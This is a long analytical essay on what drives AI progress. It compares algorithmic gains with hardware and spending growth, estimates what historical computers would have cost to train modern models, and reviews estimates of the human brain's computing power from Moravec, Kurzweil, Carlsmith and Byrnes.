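OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took roughly as much compute to train as GPT-3, released in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.2 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-20b took roughly a tenth of the 2.1 million H100 hours used for a larger sister model. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that is 3.0 × 10²³ operations. On the MMLU exam, GPT-3 scored about 44% and gpt-oss-20b about 85%. The newer model also uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, so it needs about a fiftieth as much arithmetic to produce each token.

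Physical compute hardly changed, so it can't explain the higher score. The software gain has several parts, which the score doesn't separate. GPT-3 answered the questions directly, while gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning first, which uses more compute per answer. MMLU came out a few months after GPT-3, so OpenAI could not have chosen GPT-3's training text to suit it. By 2025 developers knew the exam, and text resembling its questions was common.

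OpenAI has not published enough about the training data to show how much of it came from larger models. If much of it did, the comparison leaves out a large amount of compute. Testing both models on new questions would remove the effect of test preparation, and allowing gpt-oss-20b only a direct answer would remove the effect of longer reasoning. Measuring the effect of distillation would require retraining gpt-oss-20b without text from larger models.

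### Why running costs fall for other reasons

*Price of Progress*, a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, examines what users pay to run a model of a given quality. Prices can fall because hardware gets cheaper or because companies accept lower profits. To remove the effect of profits, the study looked only at open models, which any company can host, so competition keeps prices close to costs. It then divided out the fall in hardware prices. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, the remaining gain is about threefold a year.

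That matches the rates several studies give for training, but it measures progress in inference. Suppose a model with 5 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens performs as well as one with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. By the usual rules, the smaller model costs half as much to run and 50% more to train. A developer who expects many users will accept that trade-off, which counts as progress in inference but as a step backwards in training. Speculative decoding and a smaller KV cache also make a model cheaper to run but not to train.

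Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the threefold rate. A commenter objected that distillation should lower prices only once, when developers first adopt it, because small and large models improve together after that. Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distills Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another later distills the better Claude Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. If the two small models score the same, the price of that score has fallen 2.5-fold with no improvement in distillation itself. The commenter accepted this for models of a fixed size. Running costs can therefore keep falling as long as the largest models keep improving, which they do partly because companies train them with more compute. Some of the fall in inference prices therefore comes from earlier increases in training compute, even though the calculation attributes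 it to algorithms.

### The laboratories' own estimates

Companies that train the largest models know far more about their methods than outsiders do, but publish few measurements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2025 that laboratories regularly find "compute multipliers", ideas that give the same result with less compute. Many reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2, and a few by 10. He guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, updating the 1.68-fold rate from OpenAI's study of AlexNet-level image recognition.

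An improvement of fourfold a year would compound to a factor of 16,000 over seven years. Byrnes reads Amodei as implying a factor of at least 3,000 and can't find enough improvements to explain that much. In his own breakdown of the nanochat saving, software accounts for a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. He considers methods that let models handle long texts very important but doesn't know how to quantify them. He also notes that the gains from tuning are limited, since no chip can exceed its peak speed.

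Byrnes therefore suspects double counting. Suppose a laboratory doubles its number of chips, but communication between them lowers the fraction of peak speed it achieves from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and restore the fraction to 60%. The laboratory now does twice as much useful arithmetic as before. But if it records the rewrite as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and someone multiplies that by the doubling in chips, they get a threefold gain.

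A simpler possible explanation is that Amodei's fourfold guess includes cheaper hardware, since he gave it after noting that the 1.68-fold rate left out hardware and the efficiency of running models on it. If it does, dividing it by the usual hardware gain of 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year leaves about threefold for software, which is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. Amodei would then not have counted hardware twice, but forecasters who multiply his figure by hardware progress would.

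One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate and had not claimed fourfold progress for all seven years, and that research teams have grown a great deal and now have help from AI. Byrnes answered that easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. Another commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had not tested, and put the gain from Muon alone at about twofold. Gundlach replied that the experiments were meant to explain progress only up to 2023.

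The same critic compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two open model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. Gopher reached the same HellaSwag scores with about a tenth of the compute, without any known distillation. Byrnes replied that better data could explain this, since Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books, but so could undisclosed methods or better-tuned settings at DeepMind. He didn't consider the comparison strong evidence for either view. The older model was more efficient, so the gap reflects a difference between laboratories rather than progress over time.

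The critic's figures on tuning support Byrnes. Published training runs achieved 30% of peak speed in 2019 and 38% to 55% from 2022 to 2025, a gain of less than twofold. But the nanochat saving is weak evidence against a high rate of algorithmic progress at the leading laboratories, because it comes from a model at GPT-2's level and the largest known algorithmic gains grow with scale. A laboratory could be improving fourfold a year on its biggest models while the cost of repeating GPT-2 falls more slowly.

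Google DeepMind gave more of the credit to compute in October 2026. It attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's score, which was above the company's long-run trend, to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind can compare its own models' budgets and methods directly, so its explanation is better informed than an outside guess. But it explains only the rise above the trend, and algorithms may have contributed heavily to the trend itself.

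## What AI would have cost on earlier computers

Researchers can isolate the effect of hardware by calculating what the same AI system would have cost to train on an older machine. The answer depends heavily on which machine they choose and how they count its cost.

### A frontier model on 2012 machines

In MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson priced a training run of 10²⁶ operations, their round figure for one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. They estimate that the run would have cost about $12 billion in 2026 dollars on Titan, a leading supercomputer of 2012, and would cost $105 million on rented H100s today, 114 times less.

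Titan's peak speed was 27 quadrillion operations per second. Brown and Fogelson assume that training would have reached 25% of that, so one Titan could have done about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in its seven-year life. The run would therefore have needed the lifetime output of 67 Titans. At $97 million each to build and upgrade, plus about $30 million each for electricity, they would have cost $8.5 billion, or $12 billion adjusted for inflation. To estimate today's cost, Brown and Fogelson assume that chips run at 40% of peak speed and rent for $1.50 an hour. At the $3 an hour that Karpathy paid for nanochat, the run would cost $210 million, so the cost would have fallen only 57-fold.

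In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) estimated how large a three-month training run could get on GTX 580s, the gaming cards AlexNet's developers used, before the cards spent too much time exchanging data. Their simulation put the limit at 10²⁶ operations on 16 million cards. The cards would hold 1,024 copies of the model, each learning from different text. Each copy's layers would be divided into 32 stages, with 512 cards sharing the work of each stage. This estimate is a best case, and its network delays are guesses.

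At $300 each, the 2012 GPUs needed to train GPT-4 would have cost about $5 billion. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this with about $400 million for the roughly 20,000 A100s used for GPT-4, which makes the older hardware about 12 times as expensive. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* rounds this to ten times.

| | Brown and Fogelson | Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 machine | Titan | GTX 580 gaming cards |
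| Number format in 2012 | 64-bit | 32-bit |
| Utilization in 2012 | 25% | Over 80% |
| What the 2012 cost includes | Share of a seven-year life, plus electricity | Full price of the cards, for a three-month run |
| 2012 cost | $12 billion | $5 billion |
| Modern cost | $105 million, renting H100s | $400 million, buying A100s |
| Ratio | 114 | 12 |

### Why the two ratios differ

Precision has the largest effect on the 2012 costs. A GTX 580 can do 1.58 trillion 32-bit operations per second but only 198 billion 64-bit ones, an eighth as many. Titan's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks don't need. Its GPUs were about three times as fast at 32 bits, and at that speed the cost of using Titan would fall to roughly $4 billion.

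The 25% utilization figure is also uncertain. Brown and Fogelson chose it because Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 judged it historically reasonable. If Titan had reached the 40% they assume for the H100, its 32-bit cost would fall further, to $2.5 billion, and the 114-fold ratio would become 24-fold.

Gaming cards were also cheap. Even at 64 bits, a GTX 580 had 2.4 times the peak speed per dollar of Titan, whose price included ordinary processors, cabinets and a fast network. Together, precision, utilization and price gave the gaming cards roughly fifty times as much useful speed per dollar. Most of this advantage is missing from the totals because Erdil and Besiroglu charge the full price of the cards to three months of work, while Brown and Fogelson spread Titan's price over a period 28 times as long.

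The 12-fold ratio also compares the costs of different amounts of computation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth as many as the simulated run. Even at peak speed, 20,000 A100s could do only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. For GPT-4's actual training compute, the 2012 cards would have cost about $1 billion, only 2.5 times as much as the A100s.

A simpler comparison uses peak speed per dollar. The GTX 580 offered about 5 billion 32-bit operations per second per dollar, and an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 offers 38 billion 16-bit operations. After inflation, the gain is about tenfold, or 20% a year, compared with 40% a year for the 114-fold fall. Neither rate describes hardware progress in general, because the 20% rate compares a mass-market card with a data-centre chip that carries a large profit margin, and the 40% rate starts from a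 machine built for other kinds of science.

The purchase price also leaves out the practical problem of supplying power. A GTX 580 draws up to 244 watts, so 16 million of them would have needed almost four gigawatts, not counting cooling. Three months of that electricity would have cost about half a billion dollars at the price Brown and Fogelson assume for Titan.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

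Hardware became cheaper much more slowly than training runs grew. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models rose 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. If operations per dollar rose 49% a year, as in the price-performance study described earlier, spending must account for the rest:

growth in spending = 4.1 ÷ 1.49 = 2.75-fold a year

spending's share = log 2.75 ÷ log 4.1 = 72%

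The two rates come from different periods, since the price study covers only 2023 to 2025. If price-performance had risen 20% a year, as it did between the GTX 580 and the H100, spending's share would be 87%.

Direct estimates of cost attribute a somewhat lower share of the growth in compute to spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, added up hardware, energy and staff costs, counting only the part of the chips' value used up in training each model. The cost of the largest training runs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Compute grew 4.1-fold a year, so spending accounts for 62% of that growth on a log scale, or 49% to 80% across the interval.

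Developers spent the extra money on more chips and longer training. According to Epoch AI, chip speed has grown by a factor of 1.41 a year since 2018, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, these account for 27%, 41% and 33% of the growth in training compute. Speed is measured per chip rather than per dollar, so part of its growth comes from buying more expensive chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest systems had passed 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars.

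The split can change completely from one year to the next. Epoch AI's sales data can be used to calculate it for all AI chips sold, whatever their use. Spending on these chips was about $39 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Gain in performance per dollar | Better chips' share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 15% |
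| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 57% |

The only year in which better chips contributed more than extra spending was 2025, when buyers moved to Blackwell. The shares attributed to chips and spending over two or three years therefore depend heavily on where those years fall in Nvidia's product cycle.

The supply of AI computing power is now growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, which rises fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The rate in 2023 was roughly sixfold.

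Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips as long as leading developers keep taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This can't go on for long, because a developer with a tenth of the world's computing power, growing fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, would own all of it in about five years.

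The length of training runs is also limited. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. Brown and Fogelson note that if current trends continued, spending on a single frontier model would exceed world GDP by 2040. Once budgets grow more slowly, training compute will have to grow at closer to the pace of hardware improvement.

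### Training GPT-2 in 1999

The fastest computer of 1999 was ASCI Red, an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The supercomputer ranking TOP500 (1999) lists its speed as 2.379 trillion operations per second on Linpack, a test that solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Dividing a model's training compute by that speed gives the time ASCI Red would have needed to train it.

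| Training run | Operations | Time on ASCI Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, round figure | 10²¹ | 13 years |
| GPT-2, with 42 passes through its text | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 45 years |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 4.33 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |
| First program in the NanoGPT speedrun | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 36 days |

GPT-2 has two rows because OpenAI never published how long it trained the model. Thomas (2026) gives the figure of 42 passes in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* but calls the numbers behind it shaky. The operation count for nanochat comes from the project's log. Using nanochat's methods and data would have cut the work from over a decade to a little more than half a year on the same machine.

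Even these times are optimistic, because ASCI Red reached 74% of its peak speed on Linpack and large training runs usually reach a smaller share. At 40% of peak, training GPT-2 would have taken 25 years and training nanochat 13 months.

Memory would have been awkward but perhaps not prohibitive. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* lists ASCI Red with 1,212 gigabytes, or about 126 megabytes for each of its 9,632 processors. Ordinary training stores four numbers for every parameter: the parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's two running averages. At four bytes each, that is 24 gigabytes for GPT-2. Training one copy of the model would have filled the memory of about 190 processors, which would have had to exchange results at every layer. Lower precision would have saved memory but little time, because a Pentium II does 32-bit arithmetic no faster than 64-bit and has no 16-bit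 floating-point format.

The software and the text would have been harder to supply. The Transformer hadn't been invented in 1999, and neither had the optimizer and other refinements that make nanochat so economical. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Reddit opened in 2005. The text, about 40 gigabytes, would have fit easily in ASCI Red's 12.5 terabytes of disk space, but most of it didn't exist yet.

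The nanochat run also depended indirectly on Llama 3 70B, whose ratings guided the selection of its training text. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have occupied ASCI Red for 84,000 years. People could have chosen good text in other ways, but a seven-month run in 1999 would probably still have produced a worse model than nanochat's.

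### A language model on a Pentium II

Running a trained model takes far less computing than training it, and a small enough model can run on a home computer of the period. For *Running Llama on Windows 98*, EXO Labs bought a Pentium II computer with 128 megabytes of memory on eBay for £118.88. Its single-core processor runs at 350 megahertz, according to Tom's Hardware. EXO adapted Karpathy's 700-line program in plain C and compiled it with a 26-year-old compiler.

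| Model | Parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| stories260K | 260,000 | 39.31 |
| stories15M | 15 million | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (extrapolated) | 1 billion | 0.0093 |

The third model doesn't fit in memory, so EXO estimated its speed by timing part of it and adding the time needed to read the rest from disk. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take three hours.

Assuming two operations per parameter, all three speeds correspond to roughly 20 to 30 million operations per second, less than a tenth of the processor's peak. Better-tuned code could probably make the two small models several times faster, but the disk would still limit the largest one.

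The demonstration is good evidence that the Transformer needs no special hardware to run, but almost no evidence about reasoning on old machines, because the 260,000-parameter model only writes simple children's stories. Hackaday's *Modern AI On Vintage Hardware* (2025) rightly notes that very small models can stay coherent if their task is narrow enough. But these models were trained on millions of short stories that much larger models wrote in a small vocabulary.

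A 1999 supercomputer could easily have trained a simple story-writing Transformer with 260,000 parameters. Training it on a billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, which ASCI Red could have done in about 11 minutes. Only the Transformer design and the training text were missing.

### Whether ideas or hardware held AI back

Brown and Fogelson argue that hardware was the main constraint for 70 years. In 1948 Claude Shannon described how to predict English text from the words before it and how to score the predictions. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing networks with several layers by 1962. Several people found early versions of backpropagation, which adjusts a network by working backwards through it, long before it came into general use in the 1980s. In a 1990 review of thirty years of neural networks, Bernard Widrow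 and Michael Lehr blamed the slowness of ordinary computers for keeping the networks small.

Money could not have made up for the slowness of early computers. Brown and Fogelson estimate that running 10²⁶ operations on ENIAC, the US Army's 1946 computer, would have cost $9 billion trillion in today's money, or 70 million times current world GDP. They describe the drop from there to $12 billion on Titan as 719 trillion-fold, but the two costs differ by a factor of about 700 billion. This error affects their claim that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment between 1946 and 2012. With the correct figure, the two grew by nearly the same factor.

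Their main conclusion may still hold. They use growth rates for investment of 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and 4.3-fold since, but these look more like growth rates for training compute, because the second is close to Epoch AI's figure of 4.1-fold. If so, cheaper hardware accounts for essentially all the growth in compute up to 2012, and spending for about three-quarters of it since.

Brown and Fogelson also argue, more ambitiously, that algorithms and data follow from cheap computing. They suggest that faster machines would have produced impressive results sooner, which would have shown researchers which methods were worth pursuing and attracted people and investment. Large collections of text also depend on hardware, since computers and memory must be cheap enough for hundreds of millions of people to write online. Digitizing printed books requires character recognition, which is itself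 a form of AI.

Slower computers would have held up research. Testing one new idea with the speedrun's starting program takes 45 minutes on eight H100s. It would have taken 36 days on the best computer of 1999, if its owners had stopped their defence work to run it. Contestants set 77 records in under two years, and each record followed many failed tests. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute, so researchers with small machines would have been less likely to notice it.

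Chess gives some support to the view that algorithms, rather than hardware, held earlier computers back. *Measuring hardware overhang* uses "hardware overhang" for a situation in which computers are already good enough but algorithms are not. Its simulations suggest that a 1994 desktop PC could have beaten Kasparov with better algorithms. The essay is more cautious about other problems, since no algorithm would enable an Atari to drive a car.

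Titan provides a stronger argument, based on Brown and Fogelson's own assumptions. At 25% of peak speed, Titan could have done GPT-2's 10²¹ operations in 41 hours. That run's share of Titan's price and electricity would have been about $85,000 in 2012 dollars, only twice what OpenAI's training run cost in 2019. A well-funded laboratory could have afforded that seven years before GPT-2 if it had known what to train and had access to the machine.

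Epoch AI's records are consistent with this. Among models in the top ten for training compute, that compute grew more slowly after 2018, at about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch suggests this may be because earlier experiments used little of the available computing power, so developers could scale up quickly once they realised that larger networks worked better. On this explanation, growth slowed when training runs passed about 10²² operations and needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch isn't confident in it, partly because the date of the slowdown depends on which models are included.

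The $12 billion estimate can't settle the dispute because it assumes today's algorithm. Assuming the old algorithm on today's chips instead makes algorithmic ideas look more important. If the fitted lines from the LSTM experiments held up to 10²⁶ operations, an LSTM would need about 26,000 times as much compute as a Transformer. Renting today's chips for that would cost $2.7 trillion, far more than running the new algorithm on old chips. This figure is unreliable, however, because 10²⁶ operations is hundreds of millions of times the compute used in the largest experiment.

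The main obstacle to training a model like GPT-2 probably shifted from hardware to ideas between 1999 and 2012. In 1999, training would have taken months on the world's best computer even with methods from 2026, and over a decade with the methods OpenAI used. By 2012 it would have taken two days, but researchers lacked the Transformer and a reason to believe that training such a large model would be worthwhile. Hardware still contributed to the ideas, because cheap GPUs then helped researchers find both.

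## Estimates of computing power from the human brain

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. If researchers can work out how much computation it does, they will know an amount that is enough for human-like reasoning, provided someone writes the right software. The cost of GPT-2 on old machines doesn't show how much hardware such reasoning needs, because GPT-2 can't reason like a person.

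The computing power sufficient to match the human brain may be far more than the minimum needed. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts.

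### Two forecasts from the 1990s

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand it better than most of the brain. The retina sends signals about roughly a million patches of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one patch.

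1 million patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), the best supercomputers of the day cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few percent of that. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the required power in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier, similar forecast. He had scaled up by the number of neurons instead, got 10¹³, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030.

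In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected an ordinary personal computer to reach that speed by about 2020.

Moravec's hardware forecast was accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, does 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second. At the average price-performance of AI chips sold at the end of 2025, 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second cost about $1,100. Enough hardware to match Kurzweil's figure cost about $230,000, roughly a hundred times the price of a personal computer. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, that hardware will fall to the price of a personal computer in another 11 or 12 years.

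Kurzweil's estimate is probably too high because he assumed that neurons fire far more often than they do. If each connection performs one calculation per second instead of 200, his method gives a total of 10¹⁴ calculations per second, the same as Moravec's estimate.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's parts well enough to do what the brain does. Neurons communicate by sending brief electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. Each spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron, which fires its own spike if the voltage gets high enough. The basic estimate is

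operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³

high: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

The estimate of the firing rate is based mainly on the brain's energy budget. Carlsmith cites a calculation that if the neurons of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Direct recordings often give higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

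The number of operations per spike is much less certain. The simplest model adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. That takes one operation, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit precision would be enough. One published model also tracks how the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which takes 40 operations. A budget of 100 operations covers that and several simple models of how synapses change during learning.

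The estimate must also cover the computation that determines whether the receiving neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million operations per second for this in each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which again gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. A million operations per second is enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model of one neuron, a set of equations for the electric currents through its membrane, recalculated every tenth of a millisecond.

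This budget counts work at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second, active or not, would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Modelling individual neurons may be wasteful, though, because neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his report, Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

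### Three other methods

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina adapts to changes in light and anticipates where a moving object will be. Neural networks that predict its output more fully need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But these networks predict the spikes themselves, and nobody has shown that they need to be so large. One of them uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second on an image of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier can recognise the objects in ten much larger images per second with about half as many operations.

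The physical-limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. An ordinary 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, which reduces the limit to about 10²¹ operations per second. Matching the brain could still take more computing power than this, because the brain might do useful work that erases few bits but takes many ordinary operations to imitate. Carlsmith finds it more convincing to argue that the brain is probably nowhere near the limit, since a single spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the Landauer minimum.

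The communication method compares how fast the brain and computers move information. It assumes that a well-designed machine balances communication against arithmetic. Carlsmith did not check the resulting estimates closely and gives them little weight.

| Method | Starting point | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's retina calculation | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
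| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional | An image classifier compared with the visual cortex | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit | Energy needed to erase bits | At most 10¹⁹–7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Comparison with Nvidia's V100 GPU | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | Comparison with eight supercomputers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10%. These are personal judgements, and he warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures.

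### What biological detail costs

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS. Much of that range comes from differences in how much biological detail the computer has to imitate. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations per second. Their estimate rose to 10²² if the simulation included the brain's detailed electrical behaviour, and to 10²⁵ if it also included its chemistry. Eric Drexler compared the brain with AI systems that did similar jobs, such as recognising speech, and concluded that less than 10¹⁵ would be enough.

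The best evidence for a high figure comes from a 2020 experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to copy a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. This took a seven-layer network, which needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second to run. Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 billion neurons and gets 2 × 10²¹ operations per second for the brain. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. A real neuron may therefore do considerably more than add up its inputs. But the experiment copied a simulation rather than a living cell, it required very precise timing, and Beniaguev's team expected that a smaller network could do the same.

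Detailed simulations remain far from human scale. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Fugaku can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If the simulation had used all of that capacity and run in real time, scaling it to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second.

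More hardware alone wouldn't make a simulated brain behave like the original. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and computing power was not the main obstacle.

Imitating a machine exactly can also take far more computing power than performing its function. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Programs that imitated it well enough to play its games ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, but a nearly perfect imitation needed a 3-gigahertz processor. An AI system with human-like reasoning only has to match the brain's ability to do the tasks, so the computing power needed to simulate a brain faithfully is a poor guide to how much the system would need.

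The following table gives the price of the arithmetic alone, based on Rubin's 16-bit peak speed and Ibarra and colleagues' estimate that owning a Rubin costs $3.57 an hour.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Rubin GPUs | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.025 | $0.09 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 0.25 | $0.89 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 5 | $18 |
| Top of the mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ | 25 | $89 |
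| Beniaguev's network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 500,000 | $1.8 million |

A small company could obtain enough computing power to match any estimate up to 10¹⁷. Matching the estimate in the last row would take about seven months of Nvidia's Rubin production at the late-2026 rate.

### The case for a single gaming card

Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that there was about a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 would be enough to run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His claim assumes algorithms that nobody has invented yet, and it covers running the AI, not training it.

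He starts from Carlsmith's formula but uses 10¹⁴ synapses, a firing rate nearer 0.1 than 1 spike per second, and one operation per spike, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second. He would reduce this by perhaps another factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's method could write it directly for the chip, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it takes far longer if it has to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

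Byrnes then estimates how much an adult brain has learned, by comparison with GPT-3:

1. Compressed, GPT-3 would take up about 100 gigabytes.
2. It holds perhaps 100 times as much knowledge of vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on as any person, so a person's share is about one gigabyte.
3. About a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind.
4. The whole cortex therefore stores about 10 gigabytes, or a little under 100 billion bits.

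Ten gigabytes is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second would accumulate 10 gigabytes in 25 years. Byrnes explains the surplus of synapses partly by duplication. Each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges for itself, while a computer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. The RTX 4090 can read a trillion bytes per second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

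In 2024 Byrnes revised the 10 gigabytes to 100 but kept his conclusion. The larger amount wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and reading it all would take a tenth of a second. But he expects a good program would rarely need to read everything, much as people recall most of their memories only when something reminds them.

### Sparse signals and the size of the brain's memory

Critics of the essay objected mainly to its treatment of memory. A GPU reaches its peak speed on large matrices full of useful numbers, but each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and few fire at any moment. One critic calculated that if a GPU stored the brain's connections as ordinary matrices, at least nine entries in ten would be zeros. Processing every entry 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ operations per second. A program that skipped the zeros would have to fetch about one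 byte per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second, 100 times the RTX 4090's memory bandwidth.

Another critic, who designs AI chips, considered the memory needed to store the brain's connections. At one byte per synapse, 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each take up 68 terabytes. He estimated that storing this would take 960 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, which would cost perhaps $50 million. The same data would fill about 350 of Google's TPU v7 chips. With Carlsmith's range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the total is 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran an early simulation at the scale of the human brain, estimated that he needed 10,000 terabytes for the synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step.

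Byrnes replied that a computer needs to store what the brain knows but doesn't need to copy its wiring. This answers the objection if his estimate of 10 or 100 gigabytes is right, but a critic pointed out that the estimate is nearly circular. It assumes that a 2022 language model already stored everything needed for human-level language, which is part of what he is trying to prove. The brain may also need its spare capacity to learn from few examples, since larger networks generally learn more from each piece of data.

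The researcher David Dalrymple estimates the requirement at 1,000 operations per second for each synapse, or about 10¹⁷ for the brain, mostly because of the chemistry of learning. An AI that kept learning while it worked might need much of that computing power. Byrnes agrees that such learning is essential, but thinks it accounts for less than 1% of the brain's activity.

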